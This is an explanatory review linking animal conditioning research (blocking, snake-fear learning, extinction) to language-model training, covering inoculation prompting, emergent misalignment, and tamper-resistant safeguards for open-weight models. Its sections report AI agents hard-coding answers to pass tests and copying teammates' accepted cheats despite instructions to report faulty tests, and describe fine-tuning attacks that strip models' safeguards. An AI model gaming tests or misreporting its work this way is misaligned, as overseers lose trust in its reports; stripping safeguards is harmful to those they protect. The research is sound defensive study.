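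Harmless examples can also produce some misalignment. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, it gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Betley's group trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models showed almost no broad misconduct on the usual tests, even though the assistant's replies were identical in both datasets. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate request explained the code without implying bad intentions.

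### Giving the bad conduct another explanation

Two research groups turned this into a training method in October 2025 and called it *inoculation prompting*. Developers fine-tune a model on flawed examples with an added instruction that asks for the flaw, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions.

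The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), studied *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2, on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. During training, they added an instruction that the code should work only on that test. When evaluated without the instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems properly than one trained on the same programs without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a hack.

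Anthropic had a practical reason to be interested, because Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues there reported in November 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own reinforcement-learning environments became broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that hacking was allowed substantially reduced the broad misconduct, while ordinary RLHF afterwards left some of it in particular contexts. Africa and Holmes report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

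The public evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than the evidence from fine-tuning on examples. Africa and Holmes cite work that found only partial protection against reward hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic findings with openly available models. They acknowledged that their inoculation experiments gave little evidence for or against inoculation, because so few of the models' answers were misaligned and the error bars were so wide.

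Wichers and colleagues propose a simple formula for the effect:

change in the trait without the prompt = k × (level that training rewards − level that the prompt already produces)

Here k is the fraction of the change learned with the prompt that remains without it. In an example where k is 1, a trait is scored from 0 to 100. The model scores 20 before fine-tuning and the training examples score 80, so ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's score by 60 points. If an inoculation prompt already raises the score to 70, fine-tuning adds only 10 points, and the model scores 30 without the prompt. If the prompt raises the score to 90, fine-tuning lowers it by 10 points, and the model scores 10 without the prompt.

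Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treating a reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that the preferred answers express. If raters like answers that are both accurate and flattering, training pushes the model towards both traits. A developer can "explain away" the flattery by prompting for it, artificially raising it in the network's activity during training, subtracting a flattery score from the reward, or removing the examples that depend on it. These methods substantially reduced traits, such as overconfidence, that the researchers had planted in training data. Removing individual pieces of text was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer.

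### How close this is to blocking

The formula looks much like Rescorla and Wagner's equation, in which an animal learns in proportion to how unexpected the outcome is. In Kamin's blocking experiment, rats that had already learned that a noise predicted a shock learned little about a light later paired with the noise. The inoculation prompt would correspond to the noise, the bad conduct would correspond to the shock, and the light would correspond to everything else about the situation, which is still there when people use the model.

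A two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues, similar in design to Kamin's, gives the comparison some support. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish with that prompt in place. The model learned much less Spanish for general use, almost as little as if the prompt had asked for Spanish directly. The same procedure with "You are Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues observed one case of the overshoot, which they call "overinoculation", and this also has a parallel in animals. If two cues each fully predict an outcome and are then presented together with that same outcome, both lose strength, because together they predict more than arrives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as one of the equation's successful predictions.

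Other results fit blocking badly. A cue that predicts nothing can't block anything, so a prompt should work only if it already makes the untrained model misbehave. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which produced more of the bad conduct before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the Qwen 2 experiment, none of the prompts made the untrained model hack, and they worked anyway. Overshadowing may be a better comparison in that case. The prompt and the rest of the situation would both start with no link to hacking, and training would link hacking mostly to the prompt. This would also explain a finding that Africa and Holmes cite, that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt in training.

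It can't be the whole explanation, because instructions about something irrelevant, such as avoiding the language C#, did much worse than instructions about passing the test. Perhaps a prompt about tests becomes linked to hacking faster than a prompt about C# does, as taste becomes linked to illness faster than light does. That would be a selective association, but nobody has measured the learning rates.

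The trained behaviour also becomes tied to more prompts than the developers intend. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the formatting of those examples. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 per cent or less in most training runs. Restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. In some runs, the model also answered as Hitler after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Rats, too, respond to tones that resemble the one they learned. But a prompt with the opposite meaning should not have triggered the behaviour if it had become tied to the meaning of the instruction.

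*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness at an earlier stage of training. Related words in the prompt raised a misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. Africa and Holmes tried to avoid this by inoculating with an invented word that no user can type. In one test, the share of misaligned answers to the plain English prompt fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent. The method did not work against sycophancy or harassment, and where it did work, it hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

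Inoculation can also stop a model from learning a trait the developers want. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and used a prompt to keep it from learning the playfulness. The model did not learn empathy either, apparently because asking for playful answers already makes them more empathetic. When the two traits were playfulness and brevity, which are less related, the model learned the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. A developer who inoculates against harshness might therefore lose some candour as well.

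### When a teammate's cheat passes

A model learns less from bad examples in training when permission accompanies them, but permission at the time of use has the opposite effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In the first experiments, all the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, and 94 per cent of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

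Most other models reacted similarly. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The difference may come from training, but the ranking could depend on the task. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

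The accepted cheat shows an agent both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Vaid has evidence that both matter. Adding one sentence that said code passing the visible tests is accepted, but gave no method, raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Most agents still copied a cheat after that line, which suggests that seeing the method matters too, and 34 per cent cheated even when an AI reviewer had read the cheat and nearly always rejected it.

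The agents' weights never changed, so any new disposition had to come from the text in their context. Within the same conversation, the disposition to cheat carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 against 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating spread between neighbours without any labels, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. If a value is a disposition that shows across varied situations, these agents had not acquired one. They already tended both to follow rules and to pass tests, and the record changed which tendency they acted on. Whether training on such records would make the change permanent is unknown.

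### A double dissociation for values

None of this shows that a model links particular values to particular outcomes, the way Garcia and Koelling's rats linked taste to illness. The Deep Value Benchmark has only one outcome, the user's choice, so if models follow tradition more often than fidelity, tradition may simply be easier to notice.

A test would need training examples that always violate two values together, and two outcomes that differ in kind. Suppose every example shows an assistant cheating a job applicant by lying about the applicant's record, which is both dishonest and unfair. For one group of models, the examples end with people no longer trusting what the assistant reports. For the other, they end with resentment among the applicants. Nothing in the text identifies either the dishonesty or the unfairness as the cause. A low score alone could not replace these outcomes, because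 it would be the same for both groups.

The experimenters would then test the two values separately, using lies that treat everyone alike and unfair decisions that the assistant reports truthfully. In a crossed result, the first group would mainly stop lying and the second would mainly stop making unfair decisions. The tests would have to cover situations far from hiring and leave out the consequences. Otherwise, they would show only that the model had learned a kind of story. As in Miller and Domjan's experiment with rats, training should also include both outcomes for every model, so that the groups differ only in which outcome follows the misconduct.

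Even a clear result would not show where the link came from, since any pretrained model has been trained on many stories in which liars lose people's trust. Domjan addressed the same problem by testing one-day-old rats. The closest equivalent would be to pretrain small models on text without those stories, or with the links reversed, and repeat the experiment. If the crossed pattern disappeared or reversed, developers would know that they could set such a bias by choosing the pretraining text.

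No published experiment seems to have done this for values. In the closest work, which concerns style, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers in capitalised Spanish. A prompt asking for either Spanish or capitals kept the models from learning that trait. The pattern is crossed, but because each prompt named the trait it suppressed, it does not show that the models were readier to learn one link than another.

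## Fear of snakes and spiders: fast learning and slow unlearning

Many people fear snakes, spiders and heights, and few fear electrical outlets, although an outlet is at least as likely to have hurt them. In 1971 Seligman explained this by extending the idea of preparedness to phobias. He argued that primates learn to fear the things that threatened their ancestors after very little experience, often a single event. These fears are slow to extinguish, and reasoning does little to change them.

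Ohman and Mineka built on these ideas in 2001 with their theory of a "fear module", a brain system centred on the amygdala. They proposed that the module responds most readily to threats that recurred during evolution, and that it starts automatically, even before a person knows what they have seen. Once it starts, conscious thought has little influence on it, a property they call *encapsulation*.

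Quick learning, slow extinction and immunity to reasoning are separate claims. The best evidence for quick learning comes from monkeys, while the evidence on extinction and reasoning comes from people.

Patients' phobias fit the idea of prepared learning. In three studies covering 206 patients in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland, raters judged that most of the phobias concerned things that were probably dangerous before modern technology. But people can also learn from stories and their parents that snakes are dangerous, so these records can't show where the bias comes from.

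### Monkeys that watched a frightened monkey

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are terrified of snakes, but monkeys raised in a laboratory usually are not. Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that laboratory monkeys acquire the fear by watching a wild-reared monkey react to a snake. Eight minutes of watching produced the full effect, and the fear was as strong three months later. Learning this fear from other monkeys makes sense, since few would survive a cobra's bite to learn from it.

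Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. To make the monkeys appear just as afraid of something harmless, they edited the videotapes, replacing the snake with either a smaller toy snake or brightly coloured artificial flowers. Both versions showed the same monkey making the same movements, and only the apparent cause of its fear differed. The tapes also showed the monkey calmly reaching over wooden blocks for food.

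The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. Each watched two tapes per session for 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after this training, the experimenters placed a treat behind a toy snake or the artificial flowers and timed how long the monkey took to reach for it, up to 60 seconds. They also recorded 12 signs of fear, such as grimacing, clutching the cage and retreating to its back wall.

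After the snake tapes, monkeys took much longer to reach over the toy snake and showed more signs of fear. After the flower tapes, monkeys reached over the flowers as quickly as before. Each tape contained six one-minute scenes of fear, and in total these monkeys had spent 144 minutes watching another monkey apparently terrified of flowers, with no measurable effect.

In a second experiment, 20 other laboratory-reared monkeys watched tapes of a monkey with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw the filmed monkey fear the crocodile and stay calm near the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear the crocodile. The second group feared neither toy and was a little calmer with the rabbit than before. This also counts against sensitization, because the second group saw the crocodile shortly after seeing a terrified monkey but did not learn to fear it.

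Cook and Mineka reported no effect sizes, but their test statistics imply large ones. In the snake experiment, which object the monkeys had seen feared explained an estimated 22% or so of the variation in reaching times and 21% of the variation in signs of fear. In the crocodile experiment, the estimates were about 37% and 26%. These figures leave aside variation explained by other parts of the design and are corrected for small samples, but with so few animals they are still rough and may well be too high.

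To test whether flowers are simply a poor cue for monkeys, Cook and Mineka ran a companion experiment in which the same filmed flowers and toy snakes signaled food. The monkeys learned about equally well from both, which shows that the snakes' advantage is specific to fear. This is less than the double dissociation that Garcia and Koelling found in rats, because the flowers were no better than the snakes as a signal for food. In an earlier experiment, monkeys that watched others react fearfully to a snake and flowers presented together later feared only the snake.

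The psychologist Graham Davey objected that all the fear shown to the observers was originally a reaction to snakes. Some monkeys, such as vervets, respond differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys do too, the observers may have recognised a reaction to snakes and found it irrelevant to a flower. Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a signalling system in rhesus monkeys, and that finding one would strengthen the evolutionary case. The crocodile result also supports their view, since the observers learned to fear something else from a reaction to a snake. But a film of a monkey frightened by something other than a reptile would be a better test.

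The experiments are strong evidence that rhesus monkeys learn some fears by observation far more easily than others, and the animals' upbringing makes an inherited bias the most likely explanation. The scope of that bias is less clear. Both feared toys were reptiles, and there is little evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys may have a readiness to fear snakes that extends to similar shapes. Cook and Mineka suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but don't endanger monkeys. The experiments also can't show whether a fear of snakes extinguishes more slowly than a fear of flowers, because no group learned to fear flowers.

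### Pictures, shocks and sweat

Because it would be unethical to give volunteers a phobia, researchers pair pictures with a shock that each volunteer has rated as uncomfortable but not painful. They then measure *skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly. In a 1975 experiment by Ohman's group, one pairing of a snake picture with a shock was enough to keep people reacting to the picture through ten presentations without shock. Five pairings with a neutral picture did not have this effect. People who received the same shocks separately from the snake pictures reacted less to the snakes, so the shocks alone don't explain the result.

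Most later experiments showed each person two pictures from the same category. For example, one group might get a shock after the snake picture but never after the spider picture, while another group saw a flower and a mushroom. Researchers measured learning by how much more a person reacted to the picture paired with the shock than to the other one. If shocks make people jumpy about dangerous animals in general, both reactions rise and the difference stays the same.

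In these experiments, people typically learned about flowers and mushrooms as fast as they learned about snakes and spiders. The categories differed only after the shocks stopped, when the learned difference in response lasted longer for snakes and spiders. This supports slow extinction but not fast learning. Ohman and Mineka consider it quite possible that people learn so fast with any picture that they can't learn noticeably faster with snakes. If so, this design can't test whether fear of snakes is learned faster.

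Some evidence suggests that the outcome matters, as it should if the association is selective. In 1978 Ohman's group replaced the shock with a signal to respond as fast as possible, and the learned difference lasted longer for flowers and mushrooms. This reversed the pattern found with shock, but the result is debatable because people had shown little sign of learning about the signal during training. Edwin Cook, Robert Hodes and Peter Lang found that pictures of snakes and spiders had no clear advantage over neutral pictures when the outcome was a loud noise. An advantage appeared when the outcome also involved the skin, through a vibration or a shock. They suggested that people link small animals specifically with injury to the skin.

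Skin conductance also rises when something is merely interesting, so a lasting skin response to a snake is not necessarily fear. Heart rate better distinguishes fear from interest. After conditioning, people's hearts sped up when they saw snakes and spiders, as happens in people who fear these animals, but slowed down when they saw flowers and household objects, as happens when people pay attention.

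### Ten significant results in 27 tests

In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed the experiments on snakes and spiders. Only 10 of 27 tests had found that learned fear extinguished significantly more slowly for these animals than for neutral pictures, and they concluded that the effect replicates poorly. They suspected that journals had favoured positive results in the early years.

Counting significant results can mislead if the studies are too small, because they will usually miss a weak but real effect. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, reanalysed the same studies, corrected the count to 11 of 26, and then examined how the significant p-values were distributed. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. If there were no effect and researchers had published only results that were significant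 by chance, the significant p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Del Giudice found that they clustered near 0, as they do when an effect is real.

But the effect is small. It explains about 3.5 per cent of the variance, compared with an estimated 21 to 37 per cent for the monkeys on the same kind of measure. Without the studies from Ohman's group, the figure falls to 1.2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, an experiment would need between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's reactions to the two pictures are correlated. The median study had 54 participants, which gave it a 27 to 54 per cent chance.

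All eight tests published from 1975 to 1981 were significant, but only three of the 18 published since then were. If the true effect were 0.012, we would expect about five to ten significant results from 18 studies of median size, so three is a little low even for an effect this weak.

The largest study in the set, by Edwin Cook's group, had 292 participants and did not find slower extinction, but Ohman and Mineka count it as support. Among participants whose outcome involved the skin, people reacted to the animal paired with that outcome on 43 per cent of extinction trials and to the other animal on 36 per cent, a significant difference. For neutral pictures, the figures were 27 and 25 per cent, which did not differ significantly. These two results don't show that the seven-point gap is reliably larger than the two-point gap. The direct test of that, which Del Giudice lists for all 292 participants,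 gave a p-value of 0.27. The next largest study, with 163 people, did find slower extinction, though only after an extra round of conditioning.

Slow extinction is therefore probably real in people, but the effect is so small that Del Giudice doubts it could explain phobias. He recommends a large experiment with an analysis plan published in advance.

### Separate rates for gaining and losing a fear

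People may hold on to an association with any picture that matters to them, whether it is threatening or pleasant, which would make the snake a special case. Stussi, Pourtois and Sander tested this in *Enhanced Pavlovian Aversive Conditioning to Positive Emotional Stimuli* by pairing mild shocks with threatening, pleasant and neutral pictures. The threatening pictures were angry faces in two experiments and snakes in a third, and the pleasant ones were baby faces or erotic images. The association with shock lasted longer for both threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones.

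*Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) combined these experiments with a fourth that used angry and happy faces, for a total of 247 people. Each person saw two pictures from each category. One picture in each pair came with a shock on five of its seven presentations, and then each picture appeared six times without shock.

Extinction was clearly slower for threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones. It did not differ between threatening and pleasant pictures, and the data were about 20 times more likely if their extinction rates were equal than if they were not. The evidence on early learning was weaker. People learned faster about pleasant pictures than about neutral ones, but the data hardly indicated whether they also learned faster about threatening ones.

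Stussi then fitted several models of learning to each person's skin responses. The best one was a version of Rescorla and Wagner's equation with two learning rates. With V again standing for the strength of the link between picture and shock, the rules are:

if the shock comes: change in V = gain rate × (1 − V)

if it does not: change in V = −loss rate × V

The gain rates did not differ reliably between the categories. The loss rate was about 0.07 lower for threatening pictures than for neutral ones, and about 0.05 lower for pleasant ones, although the evidence for the pleasant pictures was weak. For example, if the loss rate for neutral pictures is 0.30, six presentations without shock would reduce a link of strength 0.8 to 0.09. For threatening pictures, the loss rate would be 0.23 and the link would fall to 0.17.

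A learning model with a single rate cannot produce this pattern, because it unlearns quickly whatever it learns quickly. If learning and unlearning have separate rates, a fear can fade slowly even if it didn't form quickly. Slow unlearning may also partly explain why early learning looks fast. Two of the seven training presentations came without a shock, and an association that weakens less on those trials will be stronger by the end of training. Designers who want an AI's values to last may likewise have to slow unlearning directly.

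The results for pleasant pictures are a problem for the fear module theory, which predicts that baby faces should have no advantage as signals for shock. They also make the bias look less like a selective association and more like a general property of the cue, though Stussi did not test other outcomes. Stussi acknowledges that threatening and pleasant pictures might also depend on two separate mechanisms that happen to have the same effect on the skin. Three of the four experiments used angry faces as the threat, so they provide less evidence about snakes than the total of 247 suggests, and none of them used spiders.

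### Guns, electrical outlets and expectations

Human volunteers have heard about snakes all their lives. Davey proposed that they come to the laboratory already expecting something unpleasant to follow a snake, and that this expectation keeps the fear response going after the shocks stop. If so, an inherited bias isn't needed to explain why the response persists.

Ohman and Mineka cite experiments on how people judge coincidences. In one, volunteers saw 72 slides of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms, each followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing. A shock followed a third of the slides in each category. People afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed those animals, but their other estimates were fairly accurate. When a chime with flashing lights replaced the tone, they did not overestimate how often it had followed the animals, even though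 they found it as noticeable as the shock.

Later experiments compared snakes and spiders with damaged electrical outlets. At the start, people expected shocks after both. By the end, the bias remained for snakes and spiders but had disappeared for outlets, even among people who were very afraid of outlets. Initial expectations therefore can't fully explain the bias, although culture might teach people firmer beliefs about snakes than about outlets. Recent events also affect the bias. Students did not normally show it for pictures of a man with a knife, but they did after knife attacks on or near their campus.

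Conditioning experiments with modern dangers have given mixed results. In one study, learned responses to snakes and spiders outlasted those to electrical outlets, and in another, responses to snakes outlasted those to guns. A third found that a gun pointing at the viewer and followed by a loud noise worked about as well as a snake followed by a shock. Ohman and Mineka attribute this to sensitization, because people reacted strongly to the pointed gun before any training and kept reacting to it even when the noise had only ever followed a gun pointing sideways. Their explanation is reasonable, but the experiment also shows how strongly people can react to a danger far too recent for evolution to have prepared them.

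Familiarity may also explain some of the human results. People see flowers and happy faces all the time without coming to harm, so they may learn about them more slowly, just as rats do with familiar tastes. In one experiment on faces, the learned response lasted longest for surprised faces, which people see less often than angry or happy ones. Familiarity doesn't explain Cook and Mineka's results, though, because their monkeys had never seen any of the objects before.

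*Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues, March 2026) compared people's reactions to ancient and modern dangers without any conditioning. The researchers showed each of 119 people pictures of one danger mixed with pictures of leaves, and measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance.

| Pictures | Share of pictures that produced a skin response | Average size of the response (kilohms) |
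|---|---|---|
| Heights | 42% | 20.7 |
| Venomous snakes | 20% | 12.2 |
| Firearms | 19% | 11.2 |
| Airborne disease | 16% | 9.8 |
| Leaves | 12% | 9.8 |

People responded to heights more often and more strongly than to anything else. Their responses to snakes and firearms did not differ significantly in frequency or strength, though with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. It also measured immediate reactions, not how fast people learn or unlearn a fear. Still, the result is evidence against treating all ancient dangers as one category, since responses to snakes were closer to responses to firearms than to responses to heights.

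### Telling people that the shocks are over

If the fear module is encapsulated, knowing that a snake picture is now harmless should not stop the fear response. Researchers test this with *instructed extinction*, in which they tell participants after training that no more shocks will come. The instruction removes the learned response to neutral pictures. In earlier experiments, the response to snakes and spiders seemed to persist after the instruction, but those experiments compared separate groups, one that saw snakes and spiders and one that saw neutral pictures.

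Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, instead compared the categories within the same people. In their first experiment, the instruction eliminated the learned response to pointed guns. The second gave inconclusive evidence that the response to snakes and spiders might persist. The third tested both kinds of picture directly. The instruction reduced the response to each, and the researchers found no difference between them. This is strong evidence against encapsulation, at least for mild fears acquired in a laboratory.

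There is better evidence that fear can start automatically. Ohman's group showed pictures for 30 milliseconds and then covered them with a scrambled image, so viewers could only guess what they had seen. People who were afraid of snakes still sweated more at the hidden snakes than at other hidden pictures. After conditioning with visible pictures, people without a phobia also kept responding to hidden snakes and spiders, but not to hidden flowers and mushrooms. However, Štolhoferová and colleagues cite work in which responses to guns pointing at the viewer also persisted when the pictures were hidden in the same way, so an automatic response doesn't prove that a fear has an ancient origin. An automatic response also doesn't make a fear immune to reasoning, since it can begin before a person has had time to think and still stop once they have.

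People with phobias usually know that their fear is excessive but feel it anyway. This observation first made it plausible that such fears are immune to reasoning, and an experiment with mild shocks cannot explain it away. According to Ohman and Mineka, though, these fears do respond to exposure therapy, in which the patient repeatedly encounters the feared thing without being harmed.

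## Making values in a model hard to remove or hard to instil

A developer who has trained a model to be honest wants the honesty to last through any later training, whereas a therapist wants a phobia to fade. The developer may also want a harmful disposition or capability to be hard to instil, so that training it in takes a great deal of data and computing power. On Seligman's scale, the model would be contraprepared for it. Both kinds of durability matter most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and train further, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

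Researchers measure a property's durability by how much further training it withstands, usually counted in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Ordinary safety training does badly on this measure. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which training on ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards.

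### Why fine-tuned behaviour slips back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this fragility *elasticity*. Further training tends to return a fine-tuned model to the behaviour it had after pretraining.

Their explanation treats a language model as a compression program. An efficient code gives short labels to likely words and long labels to unlikely ones. A word the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit to store, and a word it gave one eighth takes 3 bits. Learning to predict text is therefore the same as learning to compress it. A network of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the most common kind of text in its training data. If new data force a compromise, the fit to the smaller dataset suffers more.

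Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. In their formula, the size of a dataset takes the place of stiffness:

F ∝ size of dataset × change in the model's distance from that dataset

Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. F is the same for every dataset, so the change in distance is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If a model learned from 3 trillion words of pretraining text and 3 billion words of alignment examples, new training would move the model a thousand times further from the alignment examples than from the pretraining text.

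The formula should not be used to predict what a particular model will do. Its derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually doesn't include the pretraining text. The derivation also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution.

The experiments support the general idea. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and the reverse. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because a later version has already passed through the earlier state and may return to it easily for that reason alone.

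A second experiment tested more directly whether models tend to return to their pretrained state. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster in the second round of training. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were nearing their pretrained state.

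Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper after more pretraining, in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Both trends are discouraging, since developers keep increasing model size and data volume. But the models were small and the amount of data varied only 1.5-fold, so we can't tell from these results how strong the effect is in the largest models. Ji and colleagues leave that question open.

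Distance from pretraining is not the whole explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived equations in which the pull also depends on how uniform a model's answers are. In the simplest case, the pull at a given word is

pull = −(share of aligned answers × their uniformity) + (share of misaligned answers × their uniformity)

A negative result means a pull away from alignment. Uniformity is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible opening words, so it is 1 if the answers all open with the same word and 0.1 if they divide evenly among ten. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers are safe, and its unsafe answers divide evenly among ten opening words. If the safe answers all open with the same word, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they also divide evenly among ten words, the pull is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08.

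A real model behaved as predicted, although Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces in it. They trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the more varied sets became safer and lost their safety more slowly during later training, even when that training was unrelated to safety.

Models with emergent misalignment also recovered after a few steps of training on harmless data, but the earlier training left a trace. Researchers trained models, reversed the training until their behaviour matched the baseline, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned, whether they were being trained towards safety or misconduct. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether retraining has removed a bad disposition or only suppressed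 it.

If the amount of data matters as much as Ji and colleagues suggest, a value has to appear throughout the pretraining text to last, because a comparatively small set of examples added afterwards is easy to override. Ji and colleagues consider cleaning the pretraining data effective but not cost-effective. Varying the alignment examples costs much less, and Huang and colleagues have direct evidence that it helps, although only in models of up to 8 billion weights.

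### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also train a model to resist later training. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed this under the name "task blocking" and tested it by trying to make a language model hard to fine-tune for extracting people's demographic details. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to larger models with a method called TAR.

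TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The algorithm takes a copy, fine-tunes it for several steps as an attacker might, and measures how unsafe it has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the next copy will come out of the same treatment safer. The quantity it tries to minimise is

a × (harm after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The measure of harm turned out to matter a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model simply for making the attacker's training error large, the error shot up for a few steps and then fell again. The defence lasted longer when they rewarded uncertainty, so that an attacked model spread its predictions over many possible words.

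Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps in tests with up to 26 kinds of attack. They assumed an attacker with far less computing power than pretraining needed.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later overturned some of the original conclusions about TAR by changing details as minor as the random seed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it damaged fluency and unrelated abilities.

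In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, one of them TAR. They could make every model score above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reducing its general ability by no more than a tenth. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

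Zloczower and colleagues think the problem lies in how these defences work. They surveyed fifteen and found that each was built to withstand only a limited form of later training, such as a small change in the weights or a short simulated attack. Nothing maintains the protection once training goes beyond that. To test this, they applied six defences to four models and continued the same harmful training for 3,375 steps. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. With the fastest training they tried, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

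The results varied widely between models, as some of the runs with the fastest training show. Vaccine trains a model to refuse while its internal activity is disturbed, VAA does something similar with the model's weights, and CTRAP is designed to make harmful training destroy the model's usefulness. Ability is the average share of correct answers on four standard tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after training | Ability before | Ability after |
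|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, but it lowered the model's ability score, which was 0.664 without a defence. Each run used a single random seed, and TAR was not among the six defences. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on defences that work by slowing later training and recommends research on cryptography and network design instead.

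### Models that lose ability when misused

If a developer can't stop someone from training a model on harmful examples, they might at least make the resulting model useless. Wang and colleagues designed a method called SEAM to do this. Training changes a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its error on the current examples. SEAM adjusts the model beforehand so that the direction for harmful examples is as close as possible to the opposite of the direction for ordinary ones. Training the model on harmful examples then also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

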